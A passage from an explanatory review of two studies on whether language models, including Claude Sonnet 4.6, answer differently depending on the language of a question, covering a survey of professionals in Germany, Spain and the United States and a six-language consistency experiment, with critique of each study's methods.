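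Some of it remains, because culture varies within a country. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. A model might reasonably ask about herbal remedies more often there, but two patients in the same town may want different things.

To find out what professionals think, Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants chose between two positions. One was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that answers should reflect medical practice in the culture to which the language belongs. The researchers also had 11 open-weight models answer while playing the same roles. The table shows the average share who chose the first position:

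| Profession | People | Models playing the role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19% | 16% |
| Language technology | 61% | 80% |
| Medicine | 54% | 84% |

Anthropologists clearly favoured adapting the answer in all three countries. The other two professions were divided. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred the same answer in every language, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. In these two professions, only the German medical result differed significantly from an even split. The models greatly overstated support for uniform answers in both professions, so a developer who asked a model instead of doctors would have been misled.

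Some participants did not want to make the choice the survey forced on them. Its second option assumes that a language belongs to one cultural framework, which is untrue of Spanish. For someone who thinks that answers should follow the patient's country, whatever the language, the only suitable option was "other". Of the 44 relevant comments, 13 were mainly about keeping the medical content the same while adapting how it is communicated, and 8 stressed that language and culture are different.

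The sample also has weaknesses. Some participants came from a paid survey platform, where the main check on language-technology expertise was completing the title of a famous paper, "Attention is all you need". All three countries are wealthy and Western. The survey did not include patients as a group, and Bui and colleagues found no research that tests whether uniform or adapted answers help patients more.

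### Claude in six European languages

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) gives an example of a model that seems to infer a country from a language. Baluta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a request for emotional support in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. All the answers recommended professional help, but only the German ones included a phone number, which was for a crisis line in Germany. A German speaker in Austria or Switzerland would have needed a different number.

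This was one of 12 prompts that Baluta, a former language assessor for the US government, wrote in English and translated. They ranged from factual questions to moral problems and creative writing. Claude answered each prompt three times in each language, for 216 answers in all. It received no other instructions, and random word choice was on.

French answers were the longest, averaging 266 words, and German answers were the shortest, averaging 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, which is possible, but languages also need different numbers of words to say the same thing. German, for example, writes "gradient descent" as one word, *Gradientenabstieg*. The paper does not report how much the lengths varied between answers.

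A second measure compared the answers in other languages with the English ones by counting the short sequences of letters they shared. The French answers were the most similar to the English ones, and the German answers were the least. As Baluta acknowledges, this measure mainly reflects spelling and shared vocabulary, so two answers with the same meaning can get a low score.

Baluta also closely read the answers to five of the prompts. One prompt was "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" All three German answers asked for more information. The French ones went on to offer some reflections, and the Italian and Romanian ones gave practical advice. The paper contradicts itself about the Spanish answers. It reports in one place that Claude gave advice without mentioning the ambiguity, and in another that Claude set out several interpretations and asked which was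 right.

Another prompt was about how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers did not mention Orthodox customs such as *parastas*, a memorial service, and Baluta considers this a failure to adapt to Romanian culture. But Romanian speakers follow different religions or none. If the prompt did not mention the family's faith, a general answer could be reasonable, although mentioning Orthodox customs as one option would probably have helped many readers.

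Baluta attributes many of the differences to national culture, for example by linking the German requests for information to a German preference for precision. The study has no answers from native speakers to compare with Claude's, and only one person assessed Claude's answers. With only three answers per language, some differences between languages may be due to chance. Baluta set out to rate how well each answer met the demands of its prompt but does not report those ratings. All six languages are European and have plenty of training text, so the results provide little evidence about low-resource languages.

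Baluta also did not compare the answers with Anthropic's constitution, so the study does not test whether Claude follows it equally well in each language. A similar experiment could test how well a model follows a specification in different languages. If one of the specification's rules were "Ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous", the German answers to the prompt about not coming would have followed it and the Italian answers would have broken it. Speakers of each language would first have to confirm that the prompts are equally ambiguous in translation.
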